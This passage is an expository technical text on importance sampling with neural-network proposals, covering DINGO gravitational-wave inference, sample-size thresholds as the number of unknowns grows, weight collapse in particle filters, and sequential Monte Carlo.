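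A perfect network would have an efficiency of 100% even on pure noise, because the model still defines an exact posterior there, so low efficiency does not by itself show that the data are bad. Efficiency can also vary a lot between wave models on the same data. For GW190701, it was 0.6% with the faster wave model and 10.1% with the slower one. For one of the events of 20 February 2020, it was 13.2% with the faster model and 0.7% with the slower one.

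Efficiency can be low even when the distributions of individual unknowns are accurate, because errors anywhere in the 15-dimensional space reduce it. Dax and colleagues recommend plotting the estimate of log Z against the number of draws to distinguish a proposal that is merely too broad from one with light tails. The estimate settles if the proposal is too broad, but jumps whenever a heavily weighted draw appears if the tails are light.

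For the event GW200129, the estimates of log Z were −16,226.85 ± 0.11 for the faster wave model and −16,231.20 ± 0.05 for the slower one, which would favour the faster model by a factor of nearly 80. But Dax and colleagues found that the efficiency for this event falls towards zero as draws are added. Both the estimates and their error bars could therefore be too small, so the factor of 80 shouldn't be trusted.

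For such cases they mention a partial remedy, which is to normalize the weights in batches of k draws instead of all n together, so that no draw can count for more than k draws. Like clipping, this makes the answer more stable but adds some bias, and they advise caution.

### Tests on corrupted data

The 2023 version adds a test that the 2022 preprint lacks. Dax and colleagues gave DINGO a stretch of data that contained a "blip" (a short burst of noise in one detector) but no signal. The sample efficiency was about 0.001%, the lowest possible value with 100,000 draws.

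The researchers also tried to fool the network. Small changes to real data barely altered its output, which they credit to the noisy training data and to a first layer built around the shapes of clean signals, which filters out much of any tampering. Because small changes had so little effect, they then started from random noise and adjusted it over 400 steps until the network's posterior was almost identical to the one for GW150914. The resulting data was visibly different from the real signal.

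The weights revealed the forgery through a sharp drop in efficiency. This test used a simpler version of DINGO, whose efficiency was 1.48% on the real GW150914 data and 0.006% on the forged data (rounded to 0.01% in the paper's main text). The score compares each of the network's draws with the data actually supplied. The draws explained GW150914 well, but most of them fitted the forged data badly.

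This is encouraging, but Dax and colleagues designed the forgery only to change the network's output. They did not try to keep the weights even as well, which a determined attacker would want to do. These tests also involved the kind of failure that reweighting detects best, where the network draws plenty of samples from the wrong place.

### Neutron stars in about a second

Neutron-star mergers can also give off light, so astronomers want to know quickly where to point their telescopes. The gravitational-wave signals from these mergers last for hundreds of seconds, but DINGO becomes unreliable beyond about 16 seconds. *Real-time gravitational-wave inference for binary neutron stars using machine learning* (Dax, Green and colleagues, 2024) adapts the method to these longer signals. There are 17 unknowns, and the extra two describe how easily each star deforms.

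The main idea is to give the network an approximate chirp mass. This makes the signal's rapid oscillations predictable, so a program can remove most of them and compress the data about a hundredfold. To find this mass, the program takes ten draws for each of 241 overlapping chirp-mass ranges and picks the mass of the draw with the highest likelihood. Each range becomes a narrow prior for the main analysis, which makes the network's task easier. However, the corrected answer is right only if the chosen range contains the whole posterior, because reweighting can't restore anything outside it.

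| Test | Average efficiency |
|---|---|
| GW170817 and similar simulated signals, before the merger | 45.8% |
| 1,000 varied simulated signals, before the merger | 48.5% |
| Two real events, after the merger | 31.0% |
| Simulated signals in a planned detector, Cosmic Explorer | 35.6% |

The two real events in the average had very different efficiencies, 10.8% for GW170817 and 51.3% for GW190425. Efficiencies were higher when the signal was weak or the merger was still some time away, and lower when the signal was very strong. A strong signal narrows the posterior, so small errors in the network's output matter more.

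The correction also became much faster. On a fast graphics processor, drawing 50,000 samples takes about 0.37 seconds and scoring them takes another 0.19 seconds. Part of the speedup comes from computing the likelihood from the compressed data, which makes the score slightly approximate. Dax and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis of GW170817 with the full likelihood, which took 13 seconds. The distribution of every unknown changed by less than 0.0005 nats. Such a check is worth doing whenever someone speeds up the score, because the weights are calculated from the score and can't be used to detect errors in it.

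### Future detectors

The Einstein Telescope, planned for Europe, and Cosmic Explorer, planned for the United States, are expected to detect about 100,000 mergers a year. In *Fast and accurate parameter estimation of high-redshift sources with the Einstein Telescope*, Santoliquido, Tissino and colleagues (2025) applied DINGO-IS to a triangular design for the Einstein Telescope and found that it needed only a few minutes per source. Their follow-up, *Comparing next-generation detector configurations for high-redshift gravitational wave sources* (2025, published in *Astronomy & Astrophysics* in 2026), compares seven possible arrangements of detectors.

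The comparison used 1,000 simulated mergers of massive black holes, the same ones for every arrangement, with 100,000 draws for each merger. A merger passed if its efficiency was above 1%, which is equivalent to more than 1,000 effective draws. Between 85% and 96% of the mergers passed, depending on the arrangement. A larger network for summarizing the data helped raise the triangular arrangement's pass rate above that in the same team's earlier work.

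The failures were concentrated among the strongest signals, and efficiency fell sharply at signal-to-noise ratios around 1,000. To keep the comparison fair, Santoliquido and colleagues used only mergers that passed the efficiency check in all seven detector arrangements and had a signal-to-noise ratio above 8. This left 78% of the mergers and removed almost all the nearer, lighter systems. The check worked, but it limited the results to mergers that the network handles well, which tend not to include those with the strongest signals.

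### An unexplained disagreement about log Z

Santoliquido and colleagues also compared DINGO-IS with Bilby in detail on one simulated merger. They describe the posteriors as statistically indistinguishable, but the estimates of log Z differ by much more than their stated errors. The first column of results is for two L-shaped Einstein Telescope detectors set at an angle to each other, and the second adds Cosmic Explorer.

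| | Two Einstein Telescope detectors | With Cosmic Explorer |
|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 232 | 331 |
| Sample efficiency | 16% | 10% |
| log Z from DINGO-IS | −4,046.006 ± 0.007 | −6,180.05 ± 0.01 |
| log Z from Bilby | −4,046.29 ± 0.07 | −6,179.26 ± 0.07 |
| DINGO-IS minus Bilby | +0.28 | −0.79 |

The gaps are about 4 and 11 times the combined stated errors. With the two detectors alone, DINGO-IS's estimate of Z is about 33% higher than Bilby's. With Cosmic Explorer added, it is less than half of Bilby's. The efficiencies are good in both cases, and the paper's main text doesn't discuss the discrepancy. At least three causes are possible, and each would leave different evidence.

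If the network missed part of the posterior, DINGO-IS would come out too low. This could explain the second gap but not the first. To explain the whole second gap, the network would have to miss about 55% of the posterior, and an omission that large should normally be obvious in the distributions of the individual unknowns. If one unknown cleanly separated the missing part from the rest, its distribution would differ between the two methods by about 0.24 nats. The largest reported difference is 0.00076 nats, for the phase, the only unknown to exceed the study's threshold. Any missing mass would therefore have to be spread thinly through the posterior, or differ from the rest only in how the unknowns combine.

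Bilby's sampler could be the source of the error, making its log Z too high or too low. For example, if its new points aren't properly independent of the old ones, its estimate of how fast the remaining region shrinks can be wrong. That can shift log Z while leaving the posterior samples nearly unchanged, which fits the pattern in both columns. In that case, rerunning Bilby with more points or longer walks between them should change its value, while the DINGO-IS value should not change.

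The two programs might be computing slightly different versions of Z because their settings differ. A constant factor left out of one program's prior or likelihood would shift log Z without affecting the posterior or the efficiency, and extra sampling would not remove the gap. A constant in the prior alone would shift both columns by the same amount, so it can't explain gaps of opposite sign, but a difference in how the programs treat each detector's data could.

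The last possibility is the easiest to test, by computing the prior times the likelihood for a few explanations in both programs. If the scores differ by the same factor every time, the settings caused the discrepancy. If the scores agree, the GW151012 test could be repeated by fitting a flow to Bilby's samples and reweighting draws from it. With Cosmic Explorer included, a result near −6,179.26 would suggest that the network had missed something, and a result near −6,180.05 would suggest an error in Bilby's estimate of Z.

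## How many samples are needed as the number of unknowns grows

Each of DINGO's explanations had 15 unknowns, but a theory about the world or a full medical history could have thousands. A network can be nearly right about each unknown and still be a very poor proposal for all of them together, because the errors multiply in the weight.

### How small errors multiply

Suppose the posterior is a standard bell curve for each of d independent unknowns, written N(0, I), and the network's bell curves are 10% too wide, N(0, 1.21 I). The weight is then a product of d independent factors, one per unknown. The average of such a product is the product of the averages. The average squared weight is therefore the value given earlier for one unknown, s²/√(2s² − 1), raised to the power d. The limiting sample efficiency is its reciprocal:

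efficiency = [√(2s² − 1) / s²]^d

With s² = 1.21, the efficiency for one unknown is √1.42/1.21, or about 0.985. The table shows how the efficiency changes as unknowns are added, for this error in width and some others.

| Network's curves | d = 1 | d = 10 | d = 100 | d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% too wide | 0.9998 | 0.998 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| 5% too wide | 0.996 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.013 |
| 10% too wide | 0.985 | 0.86 | 0.22 | 0.00000023 |
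| 10% too narrow | 0.972 | 0.75 | 0.059 | 5 × 10^−13 |

For a small width error ε and d unknowns, the efficiency is close to exp(−2dε²). With 100 times as many unknowns, the width error must therefore be ten times smaller to give the same efficiency.

More samples are needed as the number of unknowns grows because the network's distribution overlaps less with the posterior. With 1,000 unknowns, the sum of their squares is about 1,000 ± 45 under the posterior and 1,210 ± 54 under the network. The two distributions hardly overlap, even though their curves for any single unknown would look nearly identical.

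DINGO's median efficiency of 10.9% with 15 unknowns is equivalent to a factor of about 0.86 per unknown. If that factor held for 100 unknowns, the efficiency would be about four in ten million. This is only an illustration, because real unknowns aren't independent or equally difficult.

### A threshold set by the forward divergence

Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that the required number of draws is roughly exp(L), where L = KL(p||q) is the forward divergence in nats. L is the posterior average of log r(z), where r(z) = p(z)/q(z) is the weight divided by Z. The result is useful when log r(z) is close to L for most explanations drawn from the posterior.

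Their first theorem covers the estimate with Z known, (1/n) Σ r(zᵢ) f(zᵢ). If n = exp(L + t) for some t ≥ 0, then

average absolute error ≤ ‖f‖ × [exp(−t/4) + 2√P(log r > L + t/2)]

Here ‖f‖ is the square root of the posterior average of f², which is at most 1 for any proposition, and P is a probability under the posterior. In the other direction, if n = exp(L − t), then for any δ between 0 and 1

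P(Ẑ ≥ (1 − δ)Z) ≤ exp(−t/2) + P(log r ≤ L − t/2)/(1 − δ)

where the probability on the left is over repeated samples. Far above the threshold, every estimate of this kind is accurate. Far below it, the estimate of Z is almost certainly too low. If s is the typical fluctuation of log r, the change happens between about exp(L − s) and exp(L + s), give or take a constant multiple of s.

The second theorem extends this to self-normalized estimates. Let ε be the square root of the expression in square brackets above. With n = exp(L + t) draws, the corrected answer is within 2‖f‖ε/(1 − ε) of the truth with probability at least 1 − 2ε.

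For the bell curves that are 10% too wide, L is log s + 1/(2s²) − 1/2 = 0.0085 nats per unknown. With 1,000 unknowns, L is about 8.5 nats, so the threshold is roughly 5,000 draws. But log r has a standard deviation of about 3.9 under the posterior, so one standard deviation either way gives a range from about 100 to 250,000 draws.

Five thousand draws would be far too few for an accurate answer. Half of the posterior's probability lies in a region that the network draws from only about once in 50,000 tries. A sample of 5,000 has about a 90% chance of missing that region, and more often than not the resulting estimate is less than half the true Z. The threshold is roughly where the estimate starts to work, and a small error requires many more draws.

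### Why the variance gives a larger number

The usual way to choose a sample size is to calculate the variance. With 1,000 unknowns, the average squared weight, 1 + χ², is about 4.4 million, so it takes about that many draws to reduce the standard deviation of Ẑ to the size of Z itself.

The variance is so large because the largest weights dominate once they are squared. Most of the average squared weight comes from explanations whose squares sum to around 850. Only about 0.03% of the posterior has a sum that low, so omitting those explanations would barely change the answer to an ordinary question. The variance can therefore be huge even when typical errors are moderate.

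The same gap appears in the earlier example of the fair and biased coins. Chatterjee and Diaconis's formulas give a threshold of about 3,700 draws based on the divergence and 2.8 million based on the variance.

How much the difference matters depends on the number of unknowns. The next table compares three sample sizes for the bell curves that are 10% too wide. The middle row gives the number of draws at which the sample covers 95% of the posterior and starts to reach the remaining 5%, where the weights are largest.

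| Draws | 1,000 unknowns | 10,000 unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold exp(L) | 5,000 | 10^37 |
| To cover 95% of the posterior | 140 million | 10^48 |
| For a 10% standard error in Ẑ | 440 million | 10^68 |

With 1,000 unknowns, the variance gives a fairly good estimate of how many draws are needed for a small error. It even gives a better guarantee than the first theorem, which requires around ten trillion draws to ensure an average error of 10%. Chatterjee and Diaconis say they did not try to find the best possible error bounds. With 10,000 unknowns, the variance overstates the number of draws needed by a factor of about 10^20, though by then every number in the column is too large to be practical.

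Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, derives necessary sample sizes from several measures of mismatch. For estimates with Z known, he shows that n must be at least roughly as large as both exp(L) and χ². If n is below either bound, then with probability at least one half the sample badly overestimates Z or gets a particular average wrong. For the χ² bound, that average is of r itself, which is sensitive to the rare large weights that matter little for ordinary questions. The χ² bound is stricter, but it is not useful when χ² is infinite, as when the samples come from a bell curve with half the target's variance. The bound from L still applies in that case.

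One of Sanz-Alonso's examples also shows how hard it is to estimate χ² by sampling. The target and the proposal are bell curves of the same width, 3.5 standard deviations apart. The paper lists a chi-squared requirement of about 10,000 draws, but the exact formula given earlier puts it at about 173,000. He had estimated χ² from 10^8 random draws. Most of the average squared weight comes from values near 7, and a standard bell curve exceeds 7 only about once in 800 billion draws. His estimate was probably too low because his draws didn't reach that far.

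Sanz-Alonso and Wang prove a sharp version of the chi-squared result for self-normalized estimates. Their theorem covers a series of problems in which 1 + χ² grows without limit. If n grows faster than (1 + χ²)^(1+δ) for some positive δ, the worst error over all bounded questions goes to zero. If n grows only as fast as (1 + χ²)^(1−δ), some question keeps a fixed error with probability approaching 1. The theorem assumes that, under the posterior, the variance of the weights stays below the square of their average. They verify this as measurements become very precise, but warn that it may fail as unknowns are added. In the example with bell curves 10% too wide, it fails once there are more than about 62 unknowns. The theorem no longer applies there, so it doesn't conflict with the lower threshold exp(L).

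### Certainty about a false proposition

The second theorem has a converse that matters more for safety than the bounds on average error. For n = exp(L − t), Chatterjee and Diaconis construct a proposition whose corrected estimate is exactly 1 with probability at least 1 − exp(−t/2), whatever the proposition's true probability.

The proposition is that r(z) is at most K = exp(L − t/2). The average of r over the network's draws is 1, so the chance that r exceeds K on a given draw is at most 1/K. The chance that it exceeds K on at least one of n draws is at most n/K = exp(−t/2). If r never exceeds K, the proposition is true for every draw, and the answer is 1 whatever the weights.

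With 10,000 unknowns and the 10% width error, L is about 85. A million draws then give t ≈ 71.5. The proposition's true probability is about 0.2%, but the corrected answer is 1, except with probability below 10^−15.

Nobody would normally ask whether r(z) is below some limit, but a natural proposition can coincide with one like this if the network gives too little probability to the explanations that make it false. Suppose the proposition is "this action is harmless", and the network almost never generates the explanations in which the action does harm. The corrected probability of harmlessness will then be 1 in almost every sample.

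### Estimating the probability of a rare harm

An absolute error of 0.01 is no use when the true probability is one in a million. Chatterjee and Diaconis's third theorem therefore concerns the relative error. Let A be the rare proposition and p_A the posterior restricted to explanations under which A holds, rescaled to sum to 1. The threshold is now exp(L_A), where L_A = KL(p_A||q). With n = exp(L_A + t) draws and Z known,

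average of |estimate/P(A) − 1| ≤ exp(−t/4) + 2√P(log r_A > L_A + t/2 given A)

where r_A = p_A/q. With n = exp(L_A − t), the estimate is probably far too low if log r_A stays close to its average.

The divergence L_A separates into two parts:

L_A = log[1/P(A)] + average of log(p/q) over p_A

The threshold is therefore 1/P(A) times the geometric average of p/q among the explanations under which A holds. For a harm with probability one in a million, a perfect network would need about a million draws. If the network generated every harmful explanation 100 times too rarely, it would need 100 million. If it were designed to generate them 1,000 times too often, in the right proportions, 1,000 draws would be enough.

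This supports training a separate proposal for the question, as in the amortized Monte Carlo integration described earlier. The theorem applies directly to that method's top sum, whose proposal should be close to p_A. But Z is unknown in practice, so the bottom sum needs enough draws too. Its threshold is exp(KL(p||q)), where q is the proposal it uses. A self-normalized estimate has to meet both thresholds with the same draws.

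### Short questions about long explanations

The weight of a draw depends on every variable in the explanation, including those that have nothing to do with the question, so a yes-or-no question isn't necessarily easy just because its answer has a single dimension.

In the example with bell curves 10% too wide, suppose the question is whether the first unknown exceeds 4.75, which has a probability of about one in a million. If the network samples only the first unknown, the threshold exp(L_A) is about 130,000 draws. This is well below a million because the network's wider curve produces extreme values more often. If the network samples all 1,000 unknowns and weights the complete explanations, the threshold is about 660 million draws. The other 999 unknowns are independent of the first, so they only add noise to the weights.

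The remedy is to sum out as many variables as possible exactly. The explanation consists of a part u that the question needs and a remainder v. If the model can compute g(u) = Σ g(u, v), summing over all values of v, the network only has to sample u, and the weight becomes g(u)/q(u). This weight is the average of the full weights over the network's distribution of v given that u, and averaging can't increase the variance. In the bell-curve example, summing out 900 of the 1,000 unknowns raises the efficiency from 0.00000023 to 0.22.

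Statisticians call this *Rao–Blackwellization*, and Doucet, Godsill and Andrieu (2000) describe how it improves sampling methods for a class of models of systems that change over time. The sum is easy in several common situations. A diagnostic model can leave out symptoms that nobody has checked and that don't cause anything observed, because their probabilities add up to 1 for each set of causes. A variable with few possible values can be summed directly. If the remaining variables follow bell curves and depend on each other linearly, the integral has a formula.

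Drawing v from its exact conditional distribution has the same effect on the weights as summing it out. The full weight is g(u, v) divided by q(u) p(v|u), which equals g(u)/q(u) because the dependence on v cancels. This is why DINGO's treatment of the phase reduces efficiency so little. Apart from the small error from using a grid of phases, the weights vary only because of the other 14 parameters.

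Exact summation isn't a general solution, because the sum over v can be as hard to compute as Z itself when the model's variables depend on each other in complicated ways. A variable can also affect the answer even if the question doesn't mention it. In the wet-grass example, a question about rain still requires summing over both states of the sprinkler, because the sprinkler could also explain the wet grass.

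### Networks that generate explanations step by step

When a network chooses the variables one at a time, its probabilities multiply along the sequence, so the divergence is a sum:

KL(p||q) = Σ over steps k of the average of KL(p(z_k | earlier choices) || q(z_k | earlier choices))

The averages are over earlier choices drawn from the posterior. Every term is positive or zero, so errors in opposite directions at different steps can't cancel.

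For example, suppose each step is a yes-or-no choice with an exact conditional probability of 0.50, and the network gives 0.58. The error is about 0.013 nats per step.

| Steps | Total divergence (nats) | Threshold exp(L) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.13 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| 1,000 | 13 | 430,000 |
| 2,000 | 26 | 1.8 × 10^11 |

Doubling the length of the explanation squares the number of draws needed. A million draws can correct for a total divergence of at most about log(1,000,000) = 13.8 nats, and less if the answer has to be accurate. Over 1,000 steps, that is an average of at most about 0.0138 nats per step.

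Forward training minimizes this divergence, averaged over simulated observations, so the training loss is directly related to the number of draws needed. When training reduces the divergence for an observation by one nat, the threshold for that observation falls by a factor of e, about 2.7. The loss includes an unknown constant, so a developer can see how much the average divergence has fallen but not how much remains.

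### Weight collapse in weather forecasting

Weather researchers met this problem long before anyone used neural networks as proposals. A *particle filter* tracks a changing system, such as the atmosphere, with a set of samples called particles. It moves each particle forward in time with a forecasting model, then weights it by how well it fits the new measurements. Each update is importance sampling with the forecast as the proposal. In large geophysical models, one particle often ends up with nearly all the weight after a few updates, or even one.

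Bengtsson, Bickel and Li (2008), in *Curse-of-dimensionality revisited*, reproduced this *weight collapse* in a simulation. Each of the d unknowns had a standard bell curve as its prior and was measured once, with noise of the same size. They drew n particles from the prior, with n growing as d^2.5, and repeated each setting 400 times. As d rose from 10 to 100, the distribution of the largest weight's share moved towards 1 despite the extra particles.

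The divergence explains why. In this set-up it averages (log 2)/2 nats per unknown, so the threshold is about 2^(d/2) particles.

| Unknowns | Particles used | Threshold 2^(d/2) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 316 | 32 |
| 50 | 17,676 | 34 million |
| 100 | 100,000 | 10^15 |

Bengtsson and colleagues argue that collapse occurs in the bell-curve case whenever (log n)/d goes to zero, and prove that the estimates converge when this ratio goes to infinity. Their general proof of collapse, for unknowns with other distributions, applies only when n grows more slowly than an exponential of d^(1/3). They and *Sharp failure rates for the bootstrap particle filter in high dimensions* (2008) therefore describe the required growth as faster than exponential. Chatterjee and Diaconis's theorem is more exact for this example. It implies that exponential growth is enough if the rate is above (log 2)/2 per unknown.

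Measurement noise with heavier tails slows collapse but doesn't prevent it. Bengtsson and colleagues tried two kinds of noise based on the Cauchy distribution, with up to 400 unknowns and 3.2 million particles. Collapse was slower when a single random factor scaled all the noise together.

*Particle Filters and Data Assimilation* (2017) briefly explains why a single particle, or draw, dominates. With many unknowns, the logarithms of the weights are distributed roughly like a bell curve with some standard deviation σ. The gap between the two largest of n log weights is about σ/√(2 log n), so the heaviest draw outweighs the next by a factor of roughly exp(σ/√(2 log n)). In the example with a 10% width error and 10,000 unknowns, σ is about 15 under the network. With a million draws, the heaviest then outweighs the next by a factor of about 17. With 100,000 unknowns, the factor is over 7,000,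 and the answer to any yes-or-no question depends almost entirely on whether it is yes for that one draw.

Adding draws narrows the gap only through the square root of log n, where n is the number of draws. To keep the factor small, √(2 log n) must be at least about σ, so n must be at least about exp(σ²/2).

### When many unknowns do no harm

The number of draws needed therefore depends on the variance of the log weight, σ², and the number of unknowns matters only through its effect on σ². *Obstacles to high-dimensional particle filtering* (2008) reaches the same conclusion for particle filters, where σ² is the variance of the log-likelihood. Its simulations of the same bell-curve example suggest that a particle filter with 200 unknowns needs at least 10^11 particles. The threshold above for 200 unknowns is 2^100, about 10^30, so the simulations probably used a much looser standard of success.

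*What the collapse of the ensemble Kalman filter tells us about particle filters* (2015) points out that weather forecasting uses so many measurements, typically millions, that even moderate contributions from each can add up to an unworkably large σ². But in some problems with many unknowns, the measurements provide information about only a few of them. *Importance Sampling* (2015) uses the term *intrinsic dimension* for measures of a problem's size that account for this.

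Sanz-Alonso and Wang give a simple version for the case where the prior is the proposal and each unknown has one noisy measurement. Let λᵢ be the prior variance of the i-th measured signal divided by the variance of its noise. Averaged over possible data, 1 + χ² is the product of the factors (1 + λᵢ). With d unknowns, the product is 2^d if every λᵢ is 1, as in the simulation by Bengtsson and colleagues. If λᵢ = 1/i², so that each measurement is less informative than the one before, the product never exceeds 3.7, however many unknowns there are.

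A problem with few unknowns can also require many samples if the measurements are very precise. Sanz-Alonso and Wang show that, with k measurements and noise of size γ, 1 + χ² grows in proportion to γ^(−k). With five measurements, halving the noise multiplies 1 + χ² by 32. They checked this with simulations of five unknowns, repeated 400 times for each setting. The weights often collapsed when n grew as γ^(−4), and much less often when it grew as γ^(−6).

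A proposal that uses the measurements can avoid this. Sanz-Alonso and Wang compare two proposals for one update of a particle filter. The standard proposal draws the new state from the forecast and ignores the new measurement. The second draws the new state from its exact distribution given the old state and the new measurement, so the weight depends only on the old state. The second proposal always has a smaller χ², which stays bounded as the measurement noise shrinks, while the standard proposal's χ² grows without limit.

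An inference network's advantage over the prior comes from using the observation to make its proposals. The number of samples it needs depends on how far its proposal distribution diverges from the posterior. Sanz-Alonso points out that high dimension hurts importance sampling only because distributions tend to move further apart as unknowns are added, which doesn't always happen. It usually will, however, for a network with errors spread over thousands of unknowns. Bengtsson and colleagues recommend reducing the number of dimensions, for example by splitting a large system into smaller parts and sampling these in sequence. Sanz-Alonso mentions tempering, which replaces one large jump from the proposal to the posterior with several smaller ones.

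## Refining the samples in stages with sequential Monte Carlo

When there are many unknowns, reweighting the network's samples once often fails because they barely overlap with the posterior. *Sequential Monte Carlo* (SMC) instead takes the samples, called particles, gradually through a series of target distributions that starts at the network's distribution and ends at the posterior. At each stage, SMC reweights the particles, copies those with large weights, and moves all the particles at random so that they can adjust to the new target.

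The usual intermediate targets, for b between 0 and 1, are

g_b(z) = q(z)^(1−b) × g(z)^b

This is the network's distribution when b is 0 and the model's score when b is 1. Raising b gradually is called annealing or tempering.

### The algorithm

1. Draw n particles from the network, give each a weight of 1, and set b = 0 and Ẑ = 1.
2. Choose the next value b′, which is larger than b and at most 1.
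3. Compute each particle's increment, u(z) = g_b′(z)/g_b(z) = [g(z)/q(z)]^(b′ − b).
4. Multiply Ẑ by the average of the increments, weighted by the current weights. Then multiply each particle's weight by its own increment.
5. Compute the effective sample size. If it is below a set fraction of n, often one half, draw n particles from the population with replacement, in proportion to their weights, and reset every weight to 1.
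6. Apply one or more Markov chain moves that preserve g_b′ to each particle.
7. Set b = b′ and return to step 2, unless b is now 1. The final particles and weights give the corrected answer through the usual self-normalized estimate.

A move preserves a target if particles that follow the target before the move still follow it afterwards. One such move is the Metropolis–Hastings step, which proposes a small random change from z to z′. If the reverse change is equally likely to be proposed, the step accepts the change with probability min(1, g_b′(z′)/g_b′(z)). The normalizing constant cancels in this ratio, so it isn't needed.

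Step 4 works because each average estimates a ratio of normalizing constants. Let Z_b be the sum of g_b over all explanations. If the particles follow g_b/Z_b, the average increment is

Σ [g_b(z)/Z_b] × [g_b′(z)/g_b(z)] = Z_b′/Z_b

Multiplying these ratios over all the stages gives Z₁/Z₀. Z₁ is Z, and Z₀ is 1 because the network's probabilities sum to 1. If the values of b are fixed in advance, the product is an unbiased estimate of Z, as in ordinary importance sampling.

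Without the moves, the stages achieve nothing, because a particle's increments multiply to g(z)/q(z), its original weight. But the moves require the program to compute q(z) for explanations that the network didn't draw, which rules out most diffusion samplers.

### Choosing the next target

A program can use the particles to choose b′. If they all have equal weights, as they do after copying, the effective sample size at b′ follows from the usual formula, with the increments u in place of the weights. The effective sample size falls as b′ rises, so the program can search for the b′ that makes it equal to a chosen fraction of n. The search takes little compute because it reuses the scores already computed. If the effective sample size is above the chosen fraction of n at b′ = 1, the program sets b′ to 1.

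In *Amortizing Tempered Sampling with Corrected Self-Training*, Nguyen, Dau and Thiéry (2026) use this rule with fractions from 0.1 to 0.8. It produced six steps for their easiest physical system and 39 for a small molecule, for which they also used the strictest fraction. Their steps start from a fixed reference distribution. Starting from an accurate network would take fewer steps, and a network that was accurate enough would need only one, which is ordinary importance sampling.

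Choosing b′ from the same particles that estimate Z introduces a small bias. One way to avoid it is to choose the values of b′ in a trial run and then repeat the run with fresh particles.

### A thousand unknowns in six stages

In the earlier example with 1,000 unknowns, the posterior was a standard bell curve for each unknown, and the network's curves had variance 1.21. A single reweighting left an effective sample size of about 2.3 for every ten million draws.

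Every intermediate target in this example is also a set of bell curves. Their precision, which is 1 divided by the variance, is (1 − b)/1.21 + b. Six stages equally spaced in the logarithm of the precision use b = 0.15, 0.31, 0.48, 0.65, 0.82 and 1. The variance falls from 1.21 to 1.17, 1.14, 1.10, 1.07, 1.03 and finally 1. Each stage divides it by 1.21^(1/6), or about 1.032, so the efficiency of each reweighting is

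[√(2 × 1.0323 − 1) / 1.0323]^1000 ≈ 0.61

The improvement comes from the greater overlap. The typical sum of the squared unknowns under the network is nearly four standard deviations from the typical sum under the posterior, but each stage has to cover only about 0.7 of a standard deviation.

The estimate of Z improves too. If the particles are independent and follow the right distribution at the start of each stage, the relative variance of Ẑ is about 6 × 0.63/n. A 10% standard error then requires about 380 particles, whereas a single reweighting requires 440 million draws.

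The comparison leaves out the computation needed for the moves, which have to restore the correct distribution at every stage. With simple random steps, a problem of this size might need around a thousand moves per particle. That would bring the total to about 2.3 million scores, still roughly 200 times fewer than a single reweighting needs. Without the moves, the population would end up as copies of the few original draws with the smallest sums of squares.

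### How the number of stages grows

Beskos, Crisan and Jasra (2011) proved in *On the Stability of Sequential Monte Carlo Methods in High Dimensions* that, under certain conditions, the number of intermediate steps only has to grow in proportion to the number of unknowns, d. Researchers studying weight collapse had conjectured that truly high-dimensional systems would need a prohibitive number of steps.

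With a fixed number of particles n, and as many stages as unknowns d, the effective sample size settles at a random value between 1 and n as d grows, even if the program never copies any particles. Copying particles a limited number of times, independent of d, can bring it closer to n. The effective sample size approaches n if the number of stages grows faster than d, as d^(1+δ) for some positive δ, but the weights collapse if it grows more slowly than d. With d stages, each processing d unknowns per particle, the total computation is proportional to nd². For questions about a fixed number of unknowns, the error shrinks as 1/√n, with a constant that doesn't depend on d.

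In the bell-curve example, the variance of the log weight in one stage is roughly proportional to d times the square of the step. With K equal steps, each step is proportional to 1/K, so the variance accumulated over all K stages is proportional to d/K. K must therefore grow in proportion to d to keep the accumulated variance constant. The next table compares this with copying at every stage, assuming perfect moves.

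| Unknowns | Stages for about 61% efficiency at each stage | Stages for about 5% overall efficiency without copying |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 19 | 60 |
| 100,000 | 60 | 600 |

With copying at every stage, the number of stages can grow as √d. However, the errors in the stage averages add up, so n must also grow as √d to keep the error of Ẑ constant. The number of stages times the number of particles therefore still grows in proportion to d.

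The theorem's assumptions are strong. Beskos and colleagues assume that the unknowns are independent and identically distributed under the target, and that the moves update each one separately. The particles start as exact draws from a flattened target, proportional to the original raised to a small positive power. The moves must forget their starting points at a similar rate at every stage and change smoothly from one stage to the next. In effect, these assumptions rule out problems where crossing between modes gets harder as unknowns are added, which is a difficulty real problems often have. Beskos and colleagues expect the analysis to be relevant to more general targets, and cite simulations with over 1,000 dimensions that ran in just over an hour. But the proof doesn't show that d stages are enough for a complicated posterior with many linked variables.

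### Building an explanation piece by piece

SMC can also build each explanation gradually, so that an early target covers only the first few variables. Let g_k be a score for the first k variables, chosen so that the last one is the full score g. At stage k, the network proposes the next variable given the earlier ones, and the program multiplies the particle's weight by

g_k(z₁, …, z_k) / [g_{k−1}(z₁, …, z_{k−1}) × q(z_k | z₁, …, z_{k−1})]

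Copying then concentrates computation on the more promising partial explanations. The best possible proposal draws z_k in proportion to g_k/g_{k−1}, so the weight doesn't depend on the value drawn.

Copying also limits how far errors multiply. In the earlier example of yes-or-no choices, a network with errors of about 0.013 nats per step needed around 430,000 draws for 1,000 steps but only about four for 100 steps. Copying every 100 steps turns the long problem into ten short ones, provided the partial scores are proportional to the true posterior probabilities of the partial explanations. Real partial scores are usually cruder, because they can't easily include evidence that depends on variables not yet sampled. Copying can then eliminate an explanation that scores badly early on but would fit the later evidence well.

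In 2016 Paige and Wood developed networks for this form of SMC. They reversed the model's arrows, as Stuhlmüller and colleagues had done, while keeping the links between variables that directly affect one another. When the reversed model split into separate groups of variables, they gave each group its own small network, and repeated parts of the model could share one. They trained the networks on simulated pairs.

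One test used the failure records of power plant pumps that George, Makov and Smith had analyzed in 1993. A single network proposed the failure rate of every pump. The program gave each pump its own population of particles, reweighted and copied these separately, and then sampled the two parameters that all the pumps shared. Averaged over ten runs, the estimates of Z were reasonable with as few as five samples and converged faster than those from ordinary importance sampling. The prior for a single pump's failure rate has no simple formula, so this scheme has no obvious default proposal, and without the network someone would have had to design one by hand.

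A second test simulated a household with 20 appliances. At each time step, the program received only a noisy total of the energy used and had to infer which appliances were on. Many of the 2^20, or about a million, possible combinations use similar amounts of energy. Paige and Wood ran 100 particles for 30 time steps and counted how many distinct histories survived. When the proposals came from the model's rules for switching appliances on and off, the particles collapsed almost immediately to a single history. The learned proposals kept more histories alive and needed less copying. This is evidence that they were better proposals, but counting the surviving histories doesn't show whether their probabilities were right.

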